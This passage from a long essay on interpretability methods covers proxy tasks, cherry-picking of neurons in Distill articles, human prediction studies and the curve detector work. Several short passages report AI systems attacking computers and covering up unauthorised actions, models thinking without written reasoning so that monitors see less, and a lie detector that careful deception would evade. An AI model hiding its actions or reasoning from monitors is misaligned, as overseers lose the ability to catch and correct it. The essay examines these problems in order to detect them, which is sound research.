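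Looking at the features was enough to correct Anthropic's mistake, just as plotting Anscombe's quartet reveals differences that its summary statistics hide. At DeepMind this would not have been enough, because features could look sensible and still perform worse than a simpler classifier. If the early field had ranked its work by reconstruction scores, it could have made both mistakes. So it is hard to argue that Distill should have asked its authors for such scores.

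A count of how many neurons researchers examined, and how many they could explain, is a different sort of number. Nobody trains a network to improve it, and it tells the reader what the pictures leave out. But it depends on the researcher's tools as well as on the network. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the company Goodfire, gives a striking comparison. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. With better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is that roughly 90 per cent have one main job. (Strictly, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.)

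The two figures come from different models and use different definitions, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress on a single scale. Cammarata warns that his figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". He included it only because early reviewers felt "unanchored" without a rough number. He also advises against directly optimizing any such cleanliness score. Still, someone who took the 1.7 per cent as a fact about neurons, rather than about neurons as seen through the tools of 2023, would have had little reason to keep studying them.

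Many researchers turned from neurons to SAEs, partly because of evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. That evidence included the circuit in *Zoom In* that spreads a car feature over dog neurons. Cammarata found that circuit with Olah in 2019 and now thinks they misread it. If he is right, a striking but misread example helped send the field to SAEs, where researchers then spent a year or more improving reconstruction scores.

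In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested individual neurons on tasks. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, then used them without further training to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output to a model's activations steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. An engineer can learn from these results when a neuron is worth using and what to use instead, but couldn't learn that from a count of 1.7 or 90 per cent. The results don't settle whether each neuron has a single meaning, because a neuron with two meanings could still be a decent detector for one of them.

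### A test that a wrong explanation can pass

Scores from experiments that change a model can also be misleading. Lin and Liu's 2026 audit of ten papers looked for "validation metric substitution", in which researchers change part of a network, measure how the output responds, and present the measurement as proof of a cause without stating the assumptions the proof depends on. Five papers did this fully and three partly. The other two, which kept the measurement separate from the assumptions, were both written to criticize existing methods.

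Lin and Liu chose the ten papers to cover four kinds of method and a mix of pioneering and recent work, and they acknowledge that the counts can't show how common the problem is in the wider literature. Their text mistakenly describes *Towards Monosemanticity* as a study of GPT-2, when it analysed a small one-layer model. A second coder for these papers might have caught the error. In their larger check of thirty papers, the two coders agreed only 57 per cent of the time on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions.

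The reasoning behind their complaint doesn't depend on the counts, though. One of the ten papers, by Makelov and colleagues, shows how an experiment can give the expected result for the wrong reason. A small invented example has the same structure.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is 0 on every real input, but raising it to 1 would make the model answer in French. A separate part of the network normally determines the output language. The layer's activations are therefore (1, 0) for French and (−1, 0) for English.

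A researcher suspects that the diagonal direction, along which both neurons rise together, encodes the language. To test this, the researcher moves the English activations along the diagonal until they match the French ones in that direction. This means adding (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). The second neuron is now at 1, so the model answers in French, as the researcher predicted, but it never produces French this way on real text.

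The same example is a problem for the smallest proxy tasks, because the researcher made just this sort of prediction, that a change would have a particular effect. Researchers can address this by stating and testing the assumption behind the prediction, here that the change doesn't activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Checking whether the second neuron's activation ever changes on ordinary text would expose the mistake. Lin and Liu want every paper with a causal claim to list such assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. Economists already work under a similar norm. This practice would add perhaps a page to a paper, and would have been just as useful to a reader of *Zoom In*.

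More ambitious tasks are harder to pass by accident, especially if researchers combine them with other evidence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They trained for reconstruction, the sort of score from which DeepMind had learned so little. But they also measured whether the descriptions became more informative during training, and checked their case studies with independent methods. They then gave the tool to automated agents investigating a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and these agents did better than agents without it.

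The blogger Yogesh objected in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the tool can hallucinate the thoughts it is meant to report. The benchmark result doesn't fully answer this, because an agent can do better on average with a tool that is sometimes wrong, but someone investigating a single incident needs to know whether a particular description is true.

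### What reviewers reward

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that publishing gives researchers too little reason to test their methods on tasks. A paper can be accepted for the novelty of its method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". People who build models have to show gains on established benchmarks, but interpretability has no comparable signal of success.

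Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability work by whether its insights lead someone to make a decision outside the field that they would not otherwise have made. They grade this by how precisely the researchers describe the action and how well they have tested it. The work on the language-model circuit that finds "Mary" in the sentence about the shop scores low on both. Orgad and colleagues still call this kind of exploratory work "imperative", because others can build on it.

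Their figure for the scale of the problem comes from the Actionable Interpretability workshop at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. For 21.8 per cent of the papers submitted, at least one reviewer said the work was not actionable enough. Papers sent to a workshop on this subject were probably more practical than most, but the reviewers also had more reason than usual to raise the point. The figure also depends on the number of reviewers per paper. If three people reviewed each paper independently, complaints in only about 8 per cent of reviews would be enough to produce the 21.8 per cent figure.

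The workshop figure counts reviewers' complaints, which doesn't show what they rewarded. To test the claim about incentives, someone would have to compare conference acceptance rates for interpretability papers with and without a practical demonstration, controlling for quality as far as possible. Until then, the claim is a plausible account from about twelve experienced researchers. It also makes Distill look less unusual. Distill's reviewers scored diagrams and conference reviewers looked for new methods, but on this account neither group had to consider how the result could be used.

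A reader of the DeepMind post offered a more hopeful interpretation, based on Kuhn's remark that paradigms win by solving problems that practitioners consider acute. If researchers could agree on a set of proxy tasks, the field would gain one of the things that Olah and his co-authors said it lacked when they explained why it had no common standards.

### Curiosity and long shots

The longest objection under the DeepMind post, evidently by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, was that choosing projects this way steers people away from important science. He thought it nearly impossible to say in advance how the greatest breakthroughs would be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had developed them, and requiring the work to pay off within ten years would have made prediction even harder. He later wrote that mechanistic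 interpretability was one of only two parts of AI safety research that seemed robustly good to him, so he thought highly of the programme DeepMind was leaving.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, gave a similar answer at a conference workshop that December. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares pragmatic interpretability to making spectacles in Venice around 1600, which was plainly useful. Galileo then pointed a telescope, which the Venetian senate valued for spotting ships, at the sky for no practical reason. A reader objected that this was not idle curiosity, since Galileo had long been working on the great questions of his time. Bau agreed and edited a paragraph to give more context on Galileo's interest in whether the Earth orbits the Sun. The corrected story partly supports DeepMind's position, because Galileo knew of a dispute that his observations might help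 to settle.

The examples of Newton, Darwin and Galileo, like those of Hooke and Schwann, were picked from successes. Interpretability's own record is a better source of evidence. Orgad and colleagues mention a 2021 account of how language models store associations. It recommended no action but inspired later methods for editing what a model knows. Potts adds the discovery of register tokens, which led to better image models. These cases show that curiosity-driven research can lead to practical improvements within a few years, but not how often it does.

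The argument depends on how often exploratory projects succeed. Suppose that each task-driven project produces one unit of value, while one exploratory project in 100 produces a discovery worth 500 and the rest produce nothing. Exploration then averages 5 units per project and is clearly the better bet. If only one in 1,000 succeeds, it averages half a unit and is the worse bet. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and the few people who have made great discoveries are poorly placed to estimate it.

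Nanda and colleagues concede most of this. They think the objection "might be true" and want some of the field to follow pure curiosity, though they disagree among themselves about how much. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described curiosity-driven research as sometimes "incredibly powerful" and recommended starting it in a promising setting and limiting its time. His team aims to spend two weeks on it before looking for a proxy task, and suggests extending that at most once if no proxy task has been found. Such a short limit suits questions about a model's behaviour better than it would have suited the early work on InceptionV1, where researchers had to understand a neuron's neighbours before they could understand the neuron.

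One reply to Ngo, evidently from Rohin Shah, was that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. Nanda and colleagues thank Shah for having been right about many of their points first. Another reader pointed out that open-ended curiosity also drove the advances in AI that safety researchers worry about. Neither reply helps to estimate how often curiosity succeeds in interpretability.

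Lindsey's team is the most interesting counterexample because it succeeded at the sort of problem DeepMind cares about. Nanda and colleagues report that the team picks an interesting question and tries many things until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a last check but not much help along the way. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 started when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Another project started from the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers then found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent its usual helpful character, and they asked only afterward whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate.

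Nanda and colleagues attribute this success to good judgement and to early access to new models, where almost any investigation finds something. They doubt that most readers have either advantage. They may be right, but they chose this team as an example because it had done well, so the comparison would leave out any group that explored for two months and found nothing.

Both teams end with an objective test, so they disagree mainly about when to use it. Neither says much about a drawback of testing last, which is that a researcher who already has a finding can look for a task on which it does well. Nanda and colleagues explicitly allow people to choose the task afterwards. Suppose a worthless finding has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test by luck. If the researcher tries ten independent tests, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one. Publishing only that test would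 again be cherry-picking, this time of test scores instead of pictures. Listing every test tried would solve most of the problem, much as reporting the number of neurons examined would have done in 2020.

Researchers using proxy tasks may also focus on the task and forget the goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark made of such confessions but miss a model that deceived people more carefully. They recommend regularly trying to break the proxy, including by testing on different data, and replacing it if it stops tracking the goal. This requires judgement, and a team whose method leads the benchmark may not want to replace it.

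### Anthropic changes its priorities

A year after the DeepMind post, the team behind the Transformer Circuits Thread made a similar move. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new ways of describing how models think.

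Most of the reasons he gives concern the models. AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and explaining such incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking". Researchers also worry that they will no longer be able to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

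This last reason complicates DeepMind's advice to begin with the simplest methods. Reading the model's written reasoning worked well in the shutdown case. But if models do more of their thinking without words, their written reasoning will reveal less, and researchers will need to look inside the model more often, even if they prefer simpler methods.

Lindsey also writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. That judgement matters for anyone deciding whether to pursue the ambition that *Zoom In* announced, but it is not about how the early articles chose their examples. Anthropic could have had all these reasons even if the neurons in Distill had been typical.

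## Whether the published neurons were typical

In a hypothetical layer of 500 neurons, 50 give a clear picture. An author who wants six clear pictures for a figure can always find them. If the author instead picked six neurons at random, all six would give clear pictures less than once in a million tries (50/500 × 49/499 × … × 45/495, or about 0.00000075).

If 450 of the 500 neurons were clear, the author's figure would look the same, so a reader can't use it to tell the two layers apart. Six neurons drawn at random would be better evidence, since all six would be clear only about half the time in the layer with 450 clear neurons. A larger random sample supports a stronger conclusion. If a researcher draws 30 neurons at random and all 30 are clear, a reader can be 95 per cent confident that at least about 90 per cent of the layer is clear. If the share of clear neurons, p, were smaller than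 that, the chance of drawing 30 clear ones, p³⁰, would be below 5 per cent.

Randomly sampling neurons doesn't show how well a picture represents what its neuron responds to. Feature visualizations and dataset examples usually leave out inputs that activate the neuron only moderately, so checking them requires a separate test.

### Impressions on both sides

Casper's evidence that the published pictures were unusual was an informal comparison of the cover of *Feature Visualization* with pictures from OpenAI Microscope. He didn't report how many pictures he had looked at or how he chose them, and he was comparing InceptionV1 with a different network, Inception-v4. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) points out that researchers had tuned feature visualization mostly on InceptionV1. Pictures from Inception-v4 might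 therefore look murkier because the method suits that network less well, even if its neurons are just as clear.

Distill's authors never claimed that every neuron was clear. *Curve Detectors* (2020) says, "Of course, we know not every neuron is meaningful," and the appendix to *Feature Visualization* warns that the later layers contain neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. Both sides accept that some neurons are unclear but disagree about how many.

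### Predicting what a neuron will do

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), a group based mainly in Tübingen, used a task with right and wrong answers instead of relying on impressions. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, they showed people images that strongly excite one channel of InceptionV1, alongside images that excite it least. The participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and picked the one they thought would excite it. Guessing gives the right answer half the time.

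In the first experiment, ten people picked correctly 82 per cent of the time after seeing feature visualizations and 92 per cent after seeing dataset examples, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without any images, they did little better than chance. If people guessed at random between two options whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 64 and 84 per cent of cases respectively (2a − 1, where a is the accuracy). A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking.

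Accuracy was reasonably high in most layers, which is good evidence that the pictures carry information about ordinary channels as well as famous ones. People who knew such networks well did no better than laypeople. That counts a little against relying on the Distill authors' long experience, though matching pictures is easier than working out what a neuron detects.

Borowski and colleagues also tested directly for cherry-picking. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* singles out some channels as particularly interpretable, and they compared these with channels drawn at random. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.18 with feature visualizations and 0.59 with dataset examples). The researchers concluded that hand-picking was a minor concern.

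This is the evidence most favourable to the Distill papers on this point, but it is weak. Only ten people took part. The hand-picked channels all came from one of the four parallel branches in InceptionV1's modules, and the appendix had none for two layers, so the researchers chose their own. Accuracy with dataset examples was already so high that the hand-picked channels had little room to do better.

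The researchers also made the task easy on purpose, because they wanted to find the best performance the pictures allowed. Participants may only have needed to notice a colour or a texture to tell the photograph that activated a channel most from the one that activated it least. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and they couldn't explain how participants had done it. Participants could also do well on a polysemantic neuron, because someone who has just seen cats and cars will recognize another cat.

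A year later, several of the same researchers tested a stronger claim, that feature visualizations show what *causes* a neuron to fire (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*). This was supposed to be the advantage of optimized images over photographs, where a dog often appears with a lawn and it is unclear which one excites the neuron. The researchers took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding a different part. In one copy the patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the channel more. The researchers sampled the units at random from nine layers and two branches of InceptionV1.

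The experiment tested 323 online workers and two of the researchers. People who saw no reference images were right 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because hiding the main object in a photograph usually matters. Those who saw feature visualizations were right 67 or 68 per cent of the time, depending on the analysis, and those who saw dataset examples or other kinds of picture were right 66 to 67 per cent of the time. The two researchers did about as well as the online workers. The optimized images therefore helped a little, but the experiment found no sign of the special advantage that their inventors had given as the reason for making them.

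In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list this kind of gain as a standard measure of an explanation:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | without)

Feature visualizations had a utility of about 7 percentage points in the patch experiment and roughly 30 in the easier 2020 experiment. They can therefore look valuable or nearly useless, depending on what people have to predict.

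### A random sample from nine networks

In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues used the original task on a much larger scale. They drew 84 units at random from each of nine image networks, picking a layer first and then a unit within it. More than 1,900 people took part, and 30 of them gave answers for each unit. People were right about 80 per cent of the time in every network with dataset examples, but did worse with feature visualizations.

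None of the eight other networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest model in the comparison, and the newest ones seemed harder. The Distill articles may therefore have used a network that was unusually easy to interpret, whether or not it was chosen for that reason. A reader who takes its neurons as typical of image networks in general will be too optimistic, even if the neurons in the articles were typical of InceptionV1.

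Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's units, roughly 7,000 by their count, would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. That is too much to repeat for every new network or method, so the next step was to automate the test.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, published at a 2024 conference, used a program that rates how similar two images look to people. Call the strongly exciting reference images E⁺ and the weakly exciting ones E⁻, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new photograph q and a set E. For each photograph, the program calculates how much better it fits the exciting set:

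Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It then compares the photograph that truly excites the unit, q⁺, with the one that doesn't, q⁻. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to a small share of the human answers. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

The scores correlated at 0.80 with people's results on individual units. Even a perfect score would have reached only about 0.82, because of chance variation in the human answers. The researchers used this tool to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units.

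They also ran the experiment most relevant to cherry-picking, using the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of the untested InceptionV1 units. The software predicted that people would be right 99 per cent of the time on the first group and 63 per cent on the second. This experiment and a similar one on another network involved 236 people. Their accuracy was close to the predictions, and random units fell clearly between the two groups.

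An author could therefore fill many figures with InceptionV1 units that people almost never misjudge, even though the same network contains dozens on which people do only slightly better than chance. The comparison with the hand-picked channels in 2020 had found no clear difference, but it didn't use the extremes and had far fewer participants. The newer result shows how much selection can matter, but not how strongly Distill's authors selected, since the 42 easiest units were selected by software.

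### Weaker activations

All the results so far concern images that excite a unit about as much as any image in the collection. For two of the nine networks, neither of them InceptionV1, the 2023 study repeated the task with less extreme photographs. Participants saw the same reference images, but the exciting photograph now came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. In a collection of a million photographs, it would still excite the unit more than 990,000 of the others do.

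On the harder test, accuracy fell sharply with dataset examples and almost to chance with feature visualizations. People could not always predict the units they had predicted well on the easier test. The researchers considered whether the harder test was unfair because very strong activations might form a separate cluster in which a unit behaves differently. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no such cluster. This is some evidence that the test was fair, but a neuron that responds to fur at its peak and to gravel somewhat below it could also have a smooth distribution.

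A neuron's weak activations may have a larger total effect on later layers than its strong ones if they are common enough. This weakens one possible defense of the early work, that strong activations deserve the most attention because each has a larger effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of a hundred photographs, one activates a neuron at 10 and another twenty activate it at 2. The weaker activations add up to 40, so an explanation of only the strong one would cover a fifth of the neuron's total output.

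In language models, even a neuron's strongest activations can be misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), the BERT study mentioned earlier, identifies the sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221 in the model's final layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described events on particular dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, they were about people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

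Neuron 221 was not a special case. Bolukbasi and colleagues drew 25 neurons at random and had two people look for a pattern in each neuron's top ten sentences. These sets were mixed with random sets of ten sentences, and the readers did not know which were random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both readers found a pattern | Readers disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
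| Random directions (weighted combinations of neurons) | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The researchers sampled neurons at random, found that most had a clear pattern, and included a control group, which looks excellent by the standards of the invented layer. But each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text they used. Random directions also looked as meaningful as neurons, so the patterns were not evidence that the model had devoted a neuron to anything.

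The explanation is partly geometric. BERT turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, or a point in space, and places similar sentences near one another. The sentences farthest in any given direction are therefore likely to be neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a subject. The collections also occupy different regions of this space, so a search in another collection finds different neighbours. Some patterns held more widely. For example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer in Quora questions as the activation of neuron 275 rose, which suggests a broader concept. But a reader can't tell from the top ten sentences alone which kind of pattern they show.

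This result may not apply to InceptionV1, which is a different kind of network. The Distill researchers also had evidence that didn't depend on a collection of photographs, namely the weights and the optimized images. The prediction experiments used only ImageNet photographs, so they could not measure this advantage of feature visualization.

The optimized images also have a problem. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether InceptionV1 processes these images the same way as photographs. They used units in the last layer because each stands for a known category, such as "cat". If the optimized image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should excite many of the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does.

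For each layer they measured how similar two patterns of activation were, and put the result on a scale:

score = (similarity of optimized image and photographs − D) / (S − D)

S is the similarity between photographs of the same category, and D is the similarity between photographs of different categories. A score of 1 means that the optimized cat is as similar to a photographed cat as another photographed cat is, and a score of 0 means that it is only as similar as a photographed aeroplane is.

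The score was near 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. One would expect some difference in the earliest layers, which respond to fine texture, but the low-scoring layers also include some that *Feature Visualization* describes as detecting parts of objects. The test covers only units for whole categories, so it doesn't prove that the picture of a curve or fur detector misleads in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining them with other methods.

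A 2020 Distill article described its own practice in similar terms. It compared a feature visualization to a variable name in a program, which replaces an arbitrary number with something easier to remember, and said the visualization was not meant to capture everything a neuron does. The advice is sound, but a reader looking at a grid of vivid pictures can easily forget it.

### Distill's attempts at coverage

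Distill also published work that covered whole layers. The most thorough was the Circuits thread's taxonomy of the first five layers of InceptionV1, which grew out of Olah's project of spending at least a little time on every neuron in the network. He and his co-authors sorted all 1,056 neurons in these layers into families, such as edge, line and fur detectors, using feature visualizations, dataset examples and the weights connecting them to earlier and later layers. Readers could click on any neuron to see its 50 strongest connections in each direction, which the authors recommended to anyone worried about cherry-picking.

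About 85 per cent of the neurons in the first layer belong to two families, one detecting edges and the other detecting colour contrasts, according to a summary in the newsletter *Dynamically Typed*. The deepest of the five layers, mixed3b, was harder to sort. The authors reported that many neurons there could no longer be described simply in terms of lines and textures but did not yet detect anything specific. Some seemed on the way to detecting parts of animals but still responded to many other things.

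The share of neurons without a family understates how much remained unexplained. The researchers called some of the families categories of convenience and had low confidence in others. They had written whole articles about a few neurons but had spent only a few minutes on many others. They chose these layers partly because they were easy to study, being close to the input and containing relatively few neurons. The taxonomy systematically covers what is probably the easiest part of the network, between a tenth and a seventh of its neurons depending on how they are counted.

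Network Dissection, an automated method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues had introduced by 2017, gives a lower figure for a deeper layer of an image network. It compares the area of a photograph where a unit fires with the area that people have labelled as, say, grass, dividing the overlap by the total area the two cover. MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that hosts the results, lists 102 of the layer's 256 units, or 40 per cent, as matching a concept.

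The threshold for a match was only 0.04. If the unit and the grass each cover 100 squares of a grid, they need to share just eight. The method can also miss or misname a unit whose concept isn't on the list of labels. The taxonomy describes a neuron that seemed to detect whiskers pointing left, though the method matched it most closely to cats. So 40 per cent is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of units that make sense.

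*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, published in Distill in 2019, presented a different kind of overview, the activation atlas. The researchers took a million random ImageNet photographs and recorded how strongly all the neurons in a layer fired at one random position in each. They arranged these million patterns on a flat map, with similar patterns close together, and divided it into a grid. Then they averaged the patterns in each square and produced an optimized image for the average. On the map for one middle layer, animal heads give way to fur, then to legs and feet, then to bare ground, beaches and open water.

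Because the photographs and positions were random, nobody could choose to leave out a confusing region. The article does zoom in on examples that its authors say they "cherry-picked" for brevity, but readers could explore the rest of the map themselves. This is probably the best answer in Distill to the criticism of showing only good cases.

The atlas doesn't settle how many neurons are clear, though, because each square shows a combination of neurons. The article's reasons for this choice are that networks rarely use neurons in isolation and that neurons might be difficult to understand that way. Averaging can also hide differences, since a square that mixes two kinds of pattern still gets a single picture. The article acknowledges that the atlas can show only what occurs in the photographs used to make it.

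Public tools showed more units than an article could. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* let readers browse every unit from layer 3a to 5b, though it recommended layer 4c, and OpenAI Microscope did the same for other networks. Casper could criticize the published pictures because OpenAI had put the unpublished ones online. Researchers who wanted to hide their failures would probably not have built such a site. But readers of both the site and the appendix had to find and count the failures themselves.

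### How the CLIP neurons came to light

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), a study of CLIP, includes a list of contributions that describes how the team found its neurons. According to that list, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh discovered the first one, which responds to Spider-Man, while looking through dataset examples, and they found many more the same way. Goh then developed a tool called "zero-shot neuron search", which made neurons easy to discover.

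The article claimed only that remarkable neurons exist, and browsing and searching are good ways to find them. But these methods reveal little about what an ordinary neuron in CLIP does, because a search returns the best match for a request and skips every neuron that matches nothing. The team added CLIP to Microscope so readers could inspect neurons that the article had left out.

Goh and colleagues examined the weaker activations of their chosen neurons more carefully than most. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images to plot what some of these neurons respond to, including the Donald Trump neuron and the neurons for regions of the world. He found that neurons sometimes show "a distinct regime change between medium and strong activations". Such a change would make a neuron's top examples a poor guide to the rest. Distill published this finding two years before the 2023 experiment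 in which people's predictions failed below the peak.

That experiment included two networks trained the same way as CLIP, though neither was OpenAI's own. In both, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than earlier ones. This trend was much weaker in networks of the same design trained only on ImageNet. If OpenAI's model is similar, then neurons from its last layers, such as those Olah described as being about geography, come from the part of the network that is easiest to interpret.

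### Where the question stands

Since 2024, researchers have also questioned whether the neuron is the right unit to count. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers that the taxonomy had covered. The autoencoders revealed features that were not apparent from individual neurons, including additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Even a complete list of the neurons in these layers would therefore have missed some features.

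The new tools did not by themselves change how people present results. Bozoukov (2025) used them in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* to study how similar features gather in the same branch of the network's later modules. The paper's abstract offers "various examples" of this, much as a Distill article might have.

However, scoring every unit has become practical. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduced separate automatic scores for how clear a unit's common theme is and whether its examples have several distinct meanings. The researchers checked these scores against human judgements. The second score addresses a weakness of the prediction task, on which a neuron that responds to both cats and cars can do well. For language models, Cammarata's estimates of 1.7 and 90 per cent show how much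 the answer still depends on the model, the tools and the definition.

The neurons printed in Distill were very probably clearer than average. One of its captions mentions hand-picking, and the 2024 experiment found a wide gap between InceptionV1's easiest units and random ones. Nobody appears to have measured how far above average the published neurons were, although software could now rank them against every other unit in the network at very little cost. A high rank would still show only that the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly look alike, which was also true of the questions about song meanings that activated BERT's neuron 221.

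## What the curve detector studies could and could not prove

Researchers at OpenAI studied ten neurons in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b far more closely than the rest of the network. Each neuron responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. The researchers expected the work to take a week, but it took months. *Curve Detectors* describes how the neurons behave, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the network builds them. Of the hand-picked examples from this period, this one should be the most likely to count as strong evidence.

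The researchers gave several reasons for studying curve detectors. Almost everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, many people doubted that they contain detectors for ears or faces, and curves lie somewhere in between. Artificial curves are easy to draw, and the layer mixed3b is close enough to the input that researchers could trace every connection back to the pixels. These properties make curve detectors a sensible test case, but also easier to explain than most neurons.

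*Curve Detectors* separates four claims that "this neuron detects curves" can mean. The first is that curves themselves, rather than something that tends to accompany them, make the neuron fire. The second is that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. The third, which the article calls purity, is that the neuron has no meaningful second function. The fourth is that the ten neurons together cover every orientation. Olah and colleagues had outlined seven arguments for these claims in *Zoom In*, four about what makes the neurons fire and three about their weights.

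### What makes the neurons fire

The first argument is feature visualization. Optimizing an image to excite one of the neurons reliably produces a curve, even with a penalty that pushes the optimizer towards different kinds of image. This is good evidence that the neuron isn't only responding to something found near curves in photographs, and that it doesn't respond about equally to two unrelated things. But optimization searches for the strongest response, so it could miss a weaker response to something else.

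Dataset examples, the second argument, can fill that gap if researchers look beyond the images that activate a neuron most strongly. *Curve Detectors* does this for neuron 3b:379, which fires in 11 per cent of cases. Many of the images that activate it most strongly are clocks, so anyone who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector. The researchers instead randomly sampled images from bands across the range of activations. Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 of these images by hand, without seeing how the neuron had responded, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves turned more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation.

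The labels matched the activations well. Strong activations came from clear curves, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat, broken or slightly turned. This makes it very unlikely that something other than curves often made the neuron fire strongly. Labelling images with both strong and weak activations is also a much better design than showing a page of top examples. However, one author, who knew the hypothesis, did all the labelling, and he labelled images for only one of the ten neurons.

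The weak activations are harder to interpret. Strong activations are so rare that they don't show up on a plot of how often each level occurs. The researchers therefore multiplied each activation level by its frequency to estimate how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of that output.

The other 45 per cent is the biggest gap in the case for purity. The researchers attributed it to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They produced pictures of what had driven the neuron in each image, and many of these showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. He had trouble judging faint curves because he was seeing afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. The researchers suggested that in such cases the neuron is "a superhuman curve detector". That may be true, but the pictures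 can't prove it, because they show what the active neurons in the previous layer respond to, and some of those are curve detectors too. If one of them misfires on noise, the picture will contain a curve that isn't in the photograph. Having several people independently label enlarged images would be a better check.

Labelling errors also make it hard to say how many curves the neuron misses. Suppose that 1,000 images in a million make it fire strongly, that all of these are curves and that no other image contains one. If the labeller wrongly marks 1 per cent of the remaining images as curves, that adds about 10,000 false curves, and the neuron appears to miss ten curves in every eleven when it has missed none. In the real data, the neuron fired weakly or not at all for most of the images labelled as curves. For this reason, the researchers gave no miss rate.

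The third argument uses synthetic curves, which avoid the problem because the researcher knows the orientation and radius of each one. Some simple drawings excited the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. The neurons tolerated a wide range of radii and largely ignored colour and brightness. They responded more weakly to angles than to curves, and more strongly as the researchers rounded the angles off. This is strong evidence against the explanation that the neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation, although straight edges at certain orientations do excite them a little.

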